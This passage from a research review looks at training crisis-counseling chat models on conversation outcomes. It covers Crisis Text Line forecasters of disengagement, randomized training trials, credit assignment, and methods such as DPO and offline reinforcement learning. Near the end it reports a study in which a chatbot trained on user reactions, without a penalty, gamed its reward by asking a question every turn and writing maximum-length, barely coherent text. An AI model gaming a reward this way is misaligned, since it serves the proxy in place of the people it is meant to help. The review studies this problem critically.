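The rank correlation is 1 if the rankings always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they never agree. The researchers first calculated it from the raw averages. They then calculated it with behavior and outcomes taken from separate conversations, and finally kept that separation and also limited comparisons to shared shifts.

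Conversation length shows why the corrections matter. Conversations that reached closure averaged 28.4 messages, and those that ended in disengagement averaged 20.0. In the raw averages, counselors with longer conversations had much higher closure rates, but this link is nearly circular because a texter who leaves early makes the conversation short. The link shrank drastically when the researchers measured length and closure in separate conversations, and it was no longer statistically significant when they also compared counselors within shifts.

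Positive tone showed the same pattern. Conversations in which counselors sounded more positive had better outcomes, but largely because of the texters. Giving more conversations to counselors who tend to be positive should therefore not be expected to raise ratings or closure rates. Buda and colleagues found a strong link between positive tone and good ratings, but they used a different label, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, a developer should be wary of rewarding positive language because of that correlation.

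Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words were still associated with helpful ratings. Althoff and colleagues also found that more successful counselors wrote longer replies, but those counselors echoed the texter less when replying to the first long message. Counselors may do best to use their own words at first and echo the texter more later, or echoing may please texters without making them feel better. We can't tell which, because the two studies used different labels.

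Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil split conversations in the same way, because a very long conversation might mean either that the counselor was slow to move forward or that the texter was reluctant from the start. This makes the link they found between looking back and higher ratings one of the more trustworthy findings about counselor behavior.

### A simulated change in who takes the conversations

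Zhang and colleagues next measured these habits in each counselor's first 40 conversations. From the habits, they trained a model to predict which of two counselors on the same shift would have the higher success rate on that shift in their next 40 conversations. They tested the model on counselors it hadn't seen.

| Information used | Correct predictions for helpful ratings | Correct predictions for closure |
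|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 50% |
| Habits in the first 40 conversations | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| Success rate in the first 40 conversations | 53.1% | 51.6% |

Counselors' habits predicted closure barely better than chance. They predicted ratings somewhat better, and did so more accurately than the counselor's own past ratings. Past ratings provide less information because, with a response rate of 29%, 40 conversations produce only about 12 ratings, while every conversation provides information about habits. Low accuracy doesn't prove that counselors hardly differ, because the model had to predict results in a single shift, where each counselor had few conversations and luck mattered a great deal.

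The researchers then simulated a service that gives more conversations to counselors with promising habits. They ranked the counselors on each shift by predicted success and imagined that the top quarter had taken every conversation. To estimate the result, they compared those counselors' actual outcomes with those of everyone on the shift. They repeated this for larger groups, such as the top half.

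Choosing the top quarter of counselors by their habits gave better ratings than the shift's actual average in 74% of 55 shifts, and choosing larger groups this way also improved on that average. Choosing counselors by their past ratings didn't improve ratings significantly. In the 138 shifts used to test closure, choosing by habits didn't help significantly, but choosing the top half or three-quarters by past closure rates did.

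The 74% is less impressive than it looks. When 87% of ratings are positive, a counselor with three rated conversations has about a 66% chance of getting only positive ratings, so a small group picked at random can beat the shift's average more than half the time. The simulation also ignores that if a quarter of the counselors took every conversation, each would have about four times as many, and might tire and do worse. Zhang and colleagues present the simulation as a check on whether a real experiment would be worthwhile, and an experiment on ratings probably would be.

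The assumption of random assignment isn't quite true either, because the service gives priority to texters who are clearly suicidal. Experienced counselors may also handle several conversations at once, so one difficult texter can affect how a counselor treats another.

### Choosing a counselor, teaching a habit and choosing a reply

Even a perfect estimate of the allocation effect wouldn't show that a habit causes success. The two corrections deal with differences between texters, but counselors also differ. Those who write longer messages may be more eloquent, and texters may be responding to the eloquence. A service could still use message length to pick good counselors, but telling everyone to write more might achieve nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Rewarding a model for longer replies would have the same flaw. The allocation effect better supports choosing which counselors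 a model should imitate, because the model might then learn the eloquence too.

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) explains why random assignment does not settle such questions. Its hypothetical experiment randomly assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot. A therapist who gets the rude one soon calms it down, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. The experiment shows the effect of being assigned to the rude chatbot, but not the effect of rudeness, because how rude each conversation became depended partly on the person. The paper's framework separates several questions about crisis counseling that are easy to confuse.

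| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which counselor should take this conversation? | Random assignment of texters to counselors |
| Which of two chatbots or training programs is better? | Random assignment of texters to the chatbots, or of counselors to the programs |
| Does warmth help? | Conversations that differ in warmth and in nothing else that matters |
| Which reply should come next? | Different replies after the same conversation so far |

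Warmth is hard to isolate because a warmer reply is usually also longer or more personal. The last question matters most for training a chat model, which has to choose one reply at a time. Fresh and Shin write the effect of a single message as

E[Y(history, reply a) − Y(history, reply b)]

where the history is everything both people have written up to that point. In the crisis archives, each history has only one reply, and the counselor chose it after reading that history. A researcher can look for similar histories that received different replies, but has to assume that they are alike in everything that affected both the reply and the outcome. Random assignment of texters to counselors doesn't guarantee that, because the conversations have already gone their own ways.

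### Experiments that changed what counselors do

The most direct way to find out whether a behavior helps is to vary it at random, but this is rarely done in crisis services. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies on the effectiveness of crisis lines published between 1990 and May 2018. Only two were randomized trials, and none examined texting. One of the trials tested programs for relatives and friends of suicidal men, and flaws in how it was run and reported cast doubt on its results.

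The other trial tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) on the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers randomly assigned 18 crisis centers to three training dates, six centers to each. Every center would eventually receive the training, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) reports results from 17 centers, covering 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people in 2008 and 2009.

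Monitors listened to the calls and rated how the callers' feelings changed. According to LivingWorks (2023), which sells the training, the monitors didn't know how each counselor had been trained, and the counselors didn't know that anyone was listening. Hoffberg and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of each change when the counselor was trained with the odds when the counselor wasn't.

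| What the monitors heard | Odds ratio for trained counselors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caller became less suicidal | 1.74 | 1.39–2.18 |
| Caller became less overwhelmed | 1.46 | 1.18–1.82 |
| Caller became more hopeful | 1.35 | 1.04–1.77 |
| Caller became less depressed | 1.31 | 1.01–1.71 |
| Counselor explored mixed feelings about dying | 1.65 | 1.19–2.28 |
| Counselor explored reasons for living | 1.46 | 1.03–2.07 |

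If 40% of callers became less suicidal with untrained counselors, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 54%. That is a worthwhile gain, and a randomized trial is much stronger evidence than a correlation between behavior and outcome. Hoffberg and colleagues call the trial the most robust evidence on the immediate effects of crisis lines, but rate its risk of bias as moderate. The researchers randomized a small number of centers rather than the 1,507 calls, so a few unusual centers could have influenced the results. The ratings also came from listeners instead of callers. If a counselor asks about reasons for living, the caller will probably mention some, and a listener may interpret that as hope.

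The trial provides much less evidence about why the training worked. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), trained counselors had longer calls but were no more likely to show empathy, build rapport or ask about suicide plans and past attempts. The researchers think this may be because the centers' routine training already covered much of the same material, especially risk assessment. Callers did better when counselors explored reasons for living or the friends and family who could help. But the researchers randomized the training, not the topics counselors explored, and reasons for living are easier to explore with a caller who has some. The evidence that exploring these topics helps is therefore still partly correlational.

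A Dutch study of online chats, a setting closer to texting, had a less encouraging result. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) compared 756 chats from before and after 55 counselors at the suicide prevention service 113 were trained in motivational interviewing. Visitors' urge to kill themselves fell by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale during the chats, and the training made almost no difference to this (0.03 points, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.30). The study wasn't randomized, and only a small share of visitors completed the second questionnaire, but it was large enough to make a big benefit from the training unlikely.

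About 93% of the counselors' responses fitted the new method, and they asked plenty of open questions. But the method is supposed to work by getting people to voice their own reasons for change, and visitors did this much less than the benchmark for good practice. Salmi and colleagues had linked open questions and similar techniques to better scores at the same service, but Janssen and colleagues' result suggests that teaching counselors these techniques may not be enough. A model could likewise learn to write like a good counselor without having the same effect on people.

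Newer experiments have randomly assigned changes in helpers' behavior but haven't measured whether the people seeking support felt better. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) describes a trial with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a peer support platform, some of whom received AI suggestions for making their replies more empathic. For safety reasons, the researchers rated only the empathy expressed in the replies and didn't ask how the people seeking support felt about them.

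*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counselors to practice with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback on their replies. Those who received feedback got better at reflecting patients' feelings and asking questions, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Those who only practiced became less empathic, by 0.52 standard deviations. The researchers' explanation is that the simulated patients were skeptical of suggestions but responded the same way to empathic and unempathic replies, so the novices learned to make fewer suggestions and gradually stopped trying to be empathic.

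A text service could run a stronger trial than any of these, because it already assigns texters to counselors roughly at random within shifts. It could teach one extra skill to a random half of its new volunteers and compare the outcomes of all their later conversations. The trial would need about 8,000 independent conversations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in closure from 72% to 74%. Conversations with the same counselor tend to have somewhat similar outcomes, which might raise the number to around 20,000 in each group, or 400 counselors with 50 conversations each. Nguyen and colleagues report that counselors take three months on average to reach 50 conversations, so a large service could finish such a trial within a year.

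## Tracing a final outcome back to single replies

A trial like this would test a skill across whole conversations. To train a chat model, a developer also has to work out how much each reply helped or hurt the final outcome. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem credit assignment.

The crudest solution is to give every reply in a conversation the same credit. Helpful replies would still earn more credit on average, because they would appear more often in conversations that end well, but it takes a lot of data for this difference to show. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likens this method to the fallacy of assuming that whatever came before an event caused it. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, equal credit works reasonably well when a model writes one answer to a math question but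 badly when it has to act over dozens of turns.

In mathematics, researchers can do better by rerunning the model. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, had language models restart their solutions 64 times from each point and counted how often they reached the right answer. Sometimes the chance of success fell sharply at a single token (a word or part of one). *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls such tokens pivotal. When one model restarted failed solutions to school math problems just before the first sharp drop, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% just after it. That difference is a measured effect of keeping the token. Researchers studying counseling have to use predictions instead, because they can't repeatedly restart a conversation with a person in crisis from the same point.

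### The forecaster

A forecaster is a model that predicts how a conversation will end and updates its prediction after every message. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) built one to warn moderators that an online discussion was heading for a personal attack. They paired each Wikipedia discussion that ended in an attack with a civil one from the same talk page, so that the model couldn't succeed just by learning which topics make people quarrel.

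Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil adapted this method to Crisis Text Line, with disengagement as the outcome. They fine-tuned a fairly small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 5,000 conversations. Half of these ended in disengagement, and texters had rated the other half as helpful. The researchers paired conversations of equal length because disengaged ones tend to be shorter. They also removed the last three messages of each conversation, which could reveal the outcome.

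The forecaster was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on predicting personal attacks in Reddit discussions, and the best was 71% accurate, though the two tasks may not be equally hard.

The 73% applies to whole conversations, not single forecasts. Under the scoring method from the 2019 study, a forecaster counts as predicting disengagement if its forecast crosses a set threshold after any message, even if it drops back later. A forecast that crosses the threshold early for a poor reason is still scored as correct if the conversation happens to end in disengagement. Tran and colleagues point out that scoring each forecast would require a true label for each message, which may be impossible to obtain.

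Researchers also train the forecaster on each conversation once, nearly complete, but use it to forecast after every message, including the first. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, tried to fix this mismatch by also training on conversations cut off at earlier points. Their model gave earlier warnings with only a small loss of accuracy on carefully labeled Wikipedia discussions, but did much worse on Reddit discussions with noisier labels. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tried both kinds of training and got the best results with nearly complete conversations.

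Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, argue that training on nearly complete conversations teaches a forecaster to detect immediate tension rather than where a conversation is going. In a sample of 84 Reddit discussions, 61% of the best forecaster's alarms came just before its own forecast fell. Human volunteers playing the same warning game raised only 24% of their alarms at such moments, because they often waited when they expected things to calm down. If the crisis forecaster overreacts in the same way, its forecast will often jump after an upsetting message and then drop back, and the counselor who happened to reply in between will seem to have rescued the conversation.

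### Moments when the next reply matters most

Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used the forecaster to look for pivotal moments, when the likely outcome depends heavily on what the counselor writes next. After each texter message, a second language model writes ten replies that a counselor might plausibly send. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on 10,000 other conversations from the service. The forecaster then estimates the probability of disengagement after each reply, and the variance of the ten estimates shows how pivotal the moment is:

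PIV = Var[ P(disengagement | conversation so far, simulated reply) ]

Two made-up cases, with five replies instead of ten, show how this works.

| Forecasts of disengagement after five possible replies | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.035 |
| 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |

In the first case, the forecasts differ from their average by 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The squares of these differences add up to 0.175, and dividing by five gives 0.035. The average risk is 40% in both cases, but the forecasts for the best and worst replies are 45 percentage points apart in the first case and only four in the second.

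The researchers also tried a simpler measure, how much the ten replies differed in meaning. Its weakness is that a question such as "What is your name?" can have countless different answers, none of which changes how the conversation goes.

High scores often followed messages in which texters asked for advice, said they didn't know what to do or disclosed something painful. Low scores often followed thanks or background information. But a low score doesn't mean the texter is safe. One low-scoring message, which the researchers paraphrased for privacy, was "I've been planning to do this for at least a week", which may well refer to suicide. Counselors learn a standard set of questions for this situation, so the ten simulated replies may have been very similar. The score depends on the replies counselors normally send, and a very different reply might still have changed the outcome.

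The simulated replies aren't always realistic either. In one published example, the texter seems to fear that confiding in someone at school will get back to their parents. Several of the ten replies encourage the texter to talk to that person, but in another the counselor says they didn't understand the last message. A few poor replies like that could raise the variance even if no real counselor would send them.

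Nobody has labeled pivotal moments in advance, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly on 1,000 conversations. Counselors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal. Their replies weren't significantly longer, so extra typing probably doesn't explain the delay. The simpler measure showed no significant difference in reply times. Counselors therefore seem to find pivotal moments harder to answer, which doesn't necessarily mean their answers matter more.

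In a second check, one of the researchers read the highest- and lowest-scoring moments from each of 20 conversations and chose the one that seemed more pivotal. The choice matched the measure in 16 conversations. With so few conversations, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from just under 60% to just over 90%, and choosing between the two extremes of a conversation is the easiest version of the task.

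The third check looked at what happened after the counselor's actual reply. The researchers measured

improvement = forecast after the texter's message − forecast after the texter's next message

The counselor's reply comes between the two messages. At pivotal moments the forecast moved much more, in both directions. It improved more often in conversations that ended well than in those that ended in disengagement, and the difference was larger at more pivotal moments.

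The researchers argue that this isn't circular, because the forecaster isn't given the real outcome. But any forecaster with accurate probabilities would produce the same pattern, even if counselors' replies made no difference. Its forecasts of disengagement have to fall, on average, in conversations that end well and rise in the others, and the two groups' average forecasts separate fastest where the forecasts change most. If half the conversations end well, the gap between the groups' average changes is four times the variance of the changes. A standard deviation of 0.02 would produce a gap of about 0.002, and a standard deviation of 0.10 would produce a gap of 0.04. The third check is therefore good evidence that the forecaster works, but weak evidence that the replies affected the outcomes. The researchers write that they haven't established a causal link.

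### Downturns and how counselors learn from them

In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of forecaster to find moments that counselors had handled badly. In each conversation that scored 1 or 2 on their five-point scale of endings, they looked for the counselor reply around which the forecast of disengagement rose most, and they called this moment the downturn. By definition, every conversation with a bad ending has a downturn, even if the forecast hardly changed.

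Downturns in the forecast often came just after texters had introduced themselves or written that they wanted to die. Some may reflect the forecaster's uncertainty more than the counselor's skill, since an early forecast is based on very little text and can easily swing. Even in mathematics, a sharp drop in the chance of success doesn't always mark the mistake. Ko and colleagues found that 32% of solutions with at least one such drop still reached the right answer, and in one example with two drops, neither came at the arithmetic error.

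Nguyen and colleagues examined whether counselors learn from these moments. They studied 1,488 counselors who had each held at least 125 conversations, and compared the average score of each counselor's first 50 conversations with that of the latest 50. Half the counselors came from the quarter who improved most and half from the quarter who improved least. They matched the two groups on early success, because a counselor who starts badly has more room to improve.

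For each downturn in a counselor's first 50 conversations, the researchers searched the counselor's latest 50 for the moment when the texter's last two messages were most similar to those at the downturn. This gave them two sets of replies to similar messages, one from early in the counselor's career and one from late. In one case, a new counselor answered a suicidal texter by praising their bravery and asking for their first name. Later, the same counselor answered a similar message by offering support and asking what had happened recently to make the texter feel this way.

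A language model (the summarizer) then described in words how the counselor's replies had changed, and a second model (the classifier) used the description to judge whether the counselor had improved. An untrained summarizer may dwell on irrelevant changes, such as a switch from "hello" to "hi". The researchers therefore trained it by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that helped the classifier reach the right answer. The reward was

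r = classifier's score for the correct answer − classifier's score for the wrong answer

If the classifier gives "improved" a score of 1.2 and "not improved" a score of 0.4, and the counselor did improve, the reward is the difference, 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% probability for the correct answer. The summarizer wrote five descriptions at a time, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers then trained the classifier on the new descriptions and repeated the process, updating one model at a time.

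Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 59.2% to 65.1% in detecting which counselors had improved. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy was only 55.7% when the descriptions were based on random moments from unsuccessful conversations instead of downturns, so downturns seem to contain extra information. Matching downturns with similar later moments mattered much less, since pairing each downturn with a random later moment still gave 58.9%.

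Predicting improvement from only the first 50 conversations was harder. For this task, the researchers compared each downturn with a similar moment in a later conversation among those 50.

| Information from the counselor's first 50 conversations | Correct predictions of later improvement |
|---|---|
| Average outcome score | 56.7% |
| Messages from all conversations | 56.9% |
| Messages from conversations that ended badly | 57.5% |
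| Messages at downturns | 60.3% |
| Descriptions of how replies changed after downturns | 61.9% |

The full method beat the best model trained on ordinary transcripts by 4.4 percentage points. Most of that gain came from simply looking at downturns, and the descriptions of change added only 1.6 points. The test set contained about 300 counselors, so 4.4 points is about 13 of them. The full method also did better when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, but this doesn't replace testing it on more counselors.

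The better results at downturns give the forecaster some independent support, because it learned from how conversations ended and had no information about counselors' careers. They don't show that the replies at those moments caused the bad endings. Differences in counselors' skill may simply be easiest to see when someone writes about wanting to die.

Nguyen and colleagues want to help services direct extra training and supervision to volunteers who are unlikely to improve through experience alone. They don't aim to replace counselors with AI, and they don't consider the system ready for real decisions, even about which volunteers need extra help. A developer who used downturns to train a chatbot would be using the method in a way it was neither designed nor tested for.

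### The forecaster as a value function

Reinforcement learning has a standard tool that closely resembles the forecaster. A value function V gives the expected final reward from the current state, assuming that the policy carries on as usual. A related function, Q, gives the expected reward after a particular action. The difference between them is the advantage of that action:

A = Q − V

Suppose the reward is 1 if the texter stays until closure and 0 if they disengage. V is then 1 minus the forecast probability of disengagement before the counselor replies, and Q is 1 minus that probability just after the reply. If the forecast falls from 0.40 to 0.35 after the reply, the reply has an advantage of 0.05.

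Nguyen and colleagues wait for the texter's next message before measuring the change, so that both forecasts follow a texter message. If the forecast has fallen to 0.25 by then, they record an improvement of 0.15. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to split such a change into a part due to the action and a part due to everything outside the actor's control:

final outcome = expected outcome at the start + sum of (skill + luck) over all steps

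In the example, 0.05 is skill and 0.10 is luck. The forecast of 0.35 should already account for the answers that usually follow such a reply, including hopeful ones that the reply may cause. The remaining 0.10 reflects a texter who responded better than expected. A developer who rewarded the reply with the full 0.15 would be crediting the counselor with the texter's progress.

Using changes in a prediction to assign credit is an established idea. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) credited each step of a game with the change in the predicted final score at that step, which made learning much faster when rewards came late. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) instead uses a language model to divide one rating for a whole session among its turns. The changes in RUDDER always add up to the difference between the first and last predictions, but this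 doesn't guarantee that the right reply gets the credit.

A value function also predicts outcomes under a particular policy. The crisis forecaster learned how conversations turn out when Crisis Text Line's volunteers write the remaining messages. A chatbot might raise a difficult subject as well as a volunteer but then handle the answer badly, so the forecast made right after it raised the subject would be too optimistic.

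### Why a change in forecast isn't a measured effect

Forecasts can also be confounded. If counselors ask about suicide mostly when they sense danger, and texters in danger leave more often, the predicted chance that a texter will leave can rise after the question even if asking makes texters more likely to stay.

A better forecaster wouldn't necessarily solve this. Zhang proves that the text, the action and the outcome may not be enough to determine even whether an action helps or harms. In a counseling version of his abstract example, 100 texters send identical messages. A supervisor tells the counselor to ask directly about suicide in 50 of the conversations and advises against it in the other 50, but the transcripts don't include this advice. All 100 conversations end well, and these records fit two opposite explanations.

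| Explanation | Good endings if every counselor asked | Good endings if no counselor asked |
|---|---|---|
| The first 50 texters needed the question, and the others would have been fine either way | 100 | 50 |
| The question would have driven away the other 50 texters, and the first 50 would have been fine either way | 50 | 100 |

Asking everyone would be the best policy under the first explanation and a terrible one under the second. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so a forecaster trained on them would make the same predictions. Real archives are rarely this extreme, but they can have a milder form of the same problem.

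Zhang therefore treats learned predictions as stand-ins for effects until someone checks them against real interventions. A crisis service could do this by randomly showing the counselor, at pivotal moments, one of two suggested replies that its supervisors consider safe. It would need about 1,200 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disengagement from 28% to 23%. If the forecaster had predicted the difference correctly, a developer would have much better reason to trust its forecasts about similar replies.

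## Training a model on outcome labels

A developer who has outcome labels, and perhaps a forecaster's estimate of how much each reply helped, can train a chat model on them in at least six ways. The easier methods keep the model close to what counselors already write, while the harder ones could in principle produce a model that is better than the average counselor but depend more on accurate labels. Researchers have tried several of these methods on emotional support conversations. No published study appears to describe a model that replies to texters and was trained on outcome labels for real crisis conversations, although a service or company may have built one privately.

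### Imitating the conversations that ended well

The easiest method is supervised fine-tuning with a filter. The developer discards conversations with poor endings and trains the model to write what counselors wrote in the rest, maximizing

Σ log p_new(counselor's reply | conversation so far), over conversations that ended well

In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) used counselors' ratings to select training chats from Sahar, a suicide prevention service for Hebrew and Arabic speakers. After each chat, Sahar's counselors rate from 1 to 5 how much they were able to help. The researchers took 1,000 chats in each language rated 4 or 5, and trained an openly available 12-billion-parameter model on 800 of them. Each counselor reply, together with everything before it, was a separate training example, so 800 Hebrew chats provided 12,100 examples. Training ran on a single graphics card,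 which a service could keep on its own premises.

On the remaining chats, the model's drafts used the same broad strategy (reflection, prompting, suggestion or neutral) as the counselor's reply 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic. Untuned models matched the counselors less often. But Astrin and colleagues didn't train a second model on randomly chosen chats, so we can't tell whether selecting the highly rated ones made any difference. The ratings also come from counselors, who often can't tell whether someone feels better. The system only drafts replies, and counselors decide what to send.

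Training a model only on conversations that reached closure probably changes little, because one outcome reveals so little about what the counselor did. Suppose counselors show a helpful habit in half of 1,000 conversations, and the habit raises the closure rate from 70% to 74%. Then 370 conversations with the habit reach closure, and 350 without it do. The habit appears in 51.4% of those 720 conversations, up from 50% of the full set. The 720 also overrepresent texters who were easier to help.

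Filtering by counselor should work better than filtering by conversation, because a counselor's average score over many conversations is far more reliable than a single score. A developer could compare counselors who worked the same shifts, then train the model on all of the best counselors' conversations, including those that ended badly. The model would also learn how good counselors handle the hardest texters, whose conversations filtering by conversation tends to remove.

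### Giving the model the outcome during training

A developer can also keep every conversation and put a label such as "ended well" or "ended badly" at the start of each transcript. The training objective becomes

Σ log p_new(counselor's reply | conversation so far, how it ended)

When the model later talks to someone, the developer always supplies the "ended well" label. With unlimited data, this would produce the same replies as filtering. Both methods learn the left-hand side of Bayes' rule:

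P(reply | history, good ending) = P(reply | history) × P(good ending | history, reply) / P(good ending | history)

With limited data, conditioning has two advantages. The model learns the language of counseling from bad conversations as well as good ones, and the labels can be more detailed than good or bad, such as a grade from 1 to 5 or the change in each answer to the Dutch service's nine questions. However, the model needs enough examples of each grade to learn how the grades differ.

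The last two terms of the formula determine how much the label changes the model's replies. In the example above, a good ending has a probability of 0.74 with the habit and 0.72 on average, a ratio of 1.03. A developer could amplify this small difference by raising the ratio to a power. The 20th power would increase the habit's share from 50% to about 75%, but it would amplify any error in the ratio just as much.

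The main weakness is that the label describes the texter as well as the counselor, so a model that always receives the "ended well" label may write "I'm glad you feel better" to someone who doesn't.

### A reward model trained on outcomes

Neither of these methods provides a score for a reply that no counselor wrote. A reward model does. Instead of comparing two replies, it reads a conversation and predicts how it ended:

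P(good ending) = sigmoid(r(conversation))

loss = −log P(the ending that actually occurred)

Scores from a model trained on outcome labels have a natural zero, unlike those from a Bradley-Terry model. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a good ending, and 0.94 means 72%. The developer can subtract the chance of a good ending predicted from the texter's first message alone, so that the model doesn't earn reward just for getting a conversation that was already likely to end well.

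Predicting the outcome is the difficult part. *Towards Understanding Counseling Conversations* (Lee, Goldwasser and Schwab Reese, 2024) reported that the language models it tested failed to predict how crisis counseling conversations turned out. Adding human annotations and descriptions written by a language model improved performance by about 15%. A year later, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained a forecaster that did much better than chance, so the earlier failure didn't show that outcomes are unpredictable. But any such model learns only from conversations with human counselors, so its score for a chatbot that writes very differently would be largely a guess.

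The developer can use the reward model to pick the best of several drafts, which is the more cautious option, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires new conversations for the reward model to score, so a person or a program has to play the texter.

### Pairs of replies with different endings

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor new conversations. It trains the chat model directly on pairs of replies. Here A would come from a conversation that ended well, and B from a similar moment in a conversation that ended badly:

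loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(p_new(A) / p_start(A)) − log(p_new(B) / p_start(B)) ] )

At the start, the two models are the same, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the expression in square brackets is 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

The formula follows from the penalty on moving away from the starting model. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to p_start × e^(r/β), which can be rearranged as

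r(reply) = β × log(p_new(reply) / p_start(reply)) + C(history)

When replies A and B answer the same message, C is the same for both and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO needs no separate reward model. In crisis records, A and B answer different texters, so C doesn't cancel. If the texter who received A was already more likely to end up calmer, DPO attributes that difference to reply A. Pairing replies to texters who had the same forecast outcome before the reply would reduce this error, provided the forecasts were accurate.

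Close matches are also rare. Althoff and colleagues could match only 38% of texters' opening messages, and conversations diverge further after that. Comparing only the texter's last two messages, as Nguyen and colleagues did, makes matches easier to find but leaves out everything the texter wrote earlier.

Even perfectly matched pairs would often point the wrong way. Suppose reply A really does lead to closure 74% of the time and reply B 70%. Among pairs with one good and one bad ending, A comes from the good conversation in

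0.74 × 0.30 / (0.74 × 0.30 + 0.26 × 0.70) = 55%

of cases. In the other 45%, training would push the model toward the worse reply. It would take about 800 pairs to be reasonably sure which of these two replies is better.

### A reward for each reply

A developer with a forecaster can separately reward each of the dozen or so counselor replies in an average conversation. The reward is the reply's advantage, the amount by which it raises the predicted chance of a good ending. The developer can then train the model to imitate every recorded reply, weighting each by e^(reward/τ), where τ (tau) controls how selective the training is. With τ at 0.05, a reply that raises the forecast by five percentage points has a weight of 2.7 and one that lowers it by five points has a weight of 0.37, so the better reply influences the model about seven times as much. This method requires no matched pairs or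 new conversations, but every error in the forecasts, including error from confounding, carries over into the rewards.

Some developers reward a model at each turn for something other than the outcome. *SupervisorBot* (Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf, 2022) compared each sentence a therapy patient spoke with the statements in a questionnaire about the relationship between patient and therapist. It used the similarity as the reward for a system that suggests topics to the therapist. This reward is a computed estimate of how well the session is going, not a rating from the patients.

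A reward for falling distress is easier to compute but riskier. *DeepSAGE* (2026), on training a model for structured therapy dialogue, instructs its human evaluators not to assume that weaker emotion means better therapy, because clients may reveal stronger feelings once they trust the counselor. Rewarding changes in a forecast of the final outcome partly avoids this problem, because a painful disclosure midway doesn't lower the total reward if the conversation recovers.

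### Offline reinforcement learning

Weighted imitation scores each reply by how counselors usually continued the conversation, whereas offline reinforcement learning can combine the best parts of different conversations. Suppose one counselor builds trust but then rushes the ending and the texter leaves, while another counselor at a similar point ends the conversation well. The model can learn to open like the first counselor and finish like the second.

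It does this by estimating the value of each reply from the value of the situation it leads to, working backward from the end:

Q(history, reply) = average of [ reward + V(next history) ]

V(history) = the highest Q of any reply at that point

The reward is zero until the conversation ends, when it equals the outcome label. The new policy then favors replies with high values:

p_new(reply | history) is proportional to p_start(reply | history) × e^(α × (Q − V))

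A larger α (alpha) moves the policy further from the counselors' habits.

Choosing the reply with the highest estimated Q is risky because it favors replies whose Q is overestimated. Suppose ten possible replies all have a true 72% chance of leading to closure, and the estimates are off by about five percentage points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 80% on average. The policy then picks the most overestimated reply, and errors are largest for replies that counselors hardly ever sent. Trying these replies in new conversations would correct the estimates by showing that the replies were no better, but a model trained only on recorded conversations never gets that correction.

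Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, showed that training chatbots on users' reactions can go badly. They had people chat with more than 40 different chatbots over several months and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response. They based the reward mainly on users' reactions, such as positive wording, longer messages and typed laughter, and added a reward when the bot asked a question. They then trained new chatbots on this data, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, one bot learned to ask a question at every turn and always write to the maximum length, in sentences that barely made sense. With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Ninety paid testers rated the bots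 on five seven-point scales. The bots trained with the penalty scored 14.0 to 14.7 out of 35, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 for the others.

These scores are low by today's standards, and the bots were rated no better than the model they started from, although users reacted more positively to the bots. Rewarding positive wording produced better ratings (15.4) than rewarding users' explicit votes on replies (13.0), which is more encouraging for outcome labels. Jaques and colleagues think the votes worked less well because people voted too rarely.

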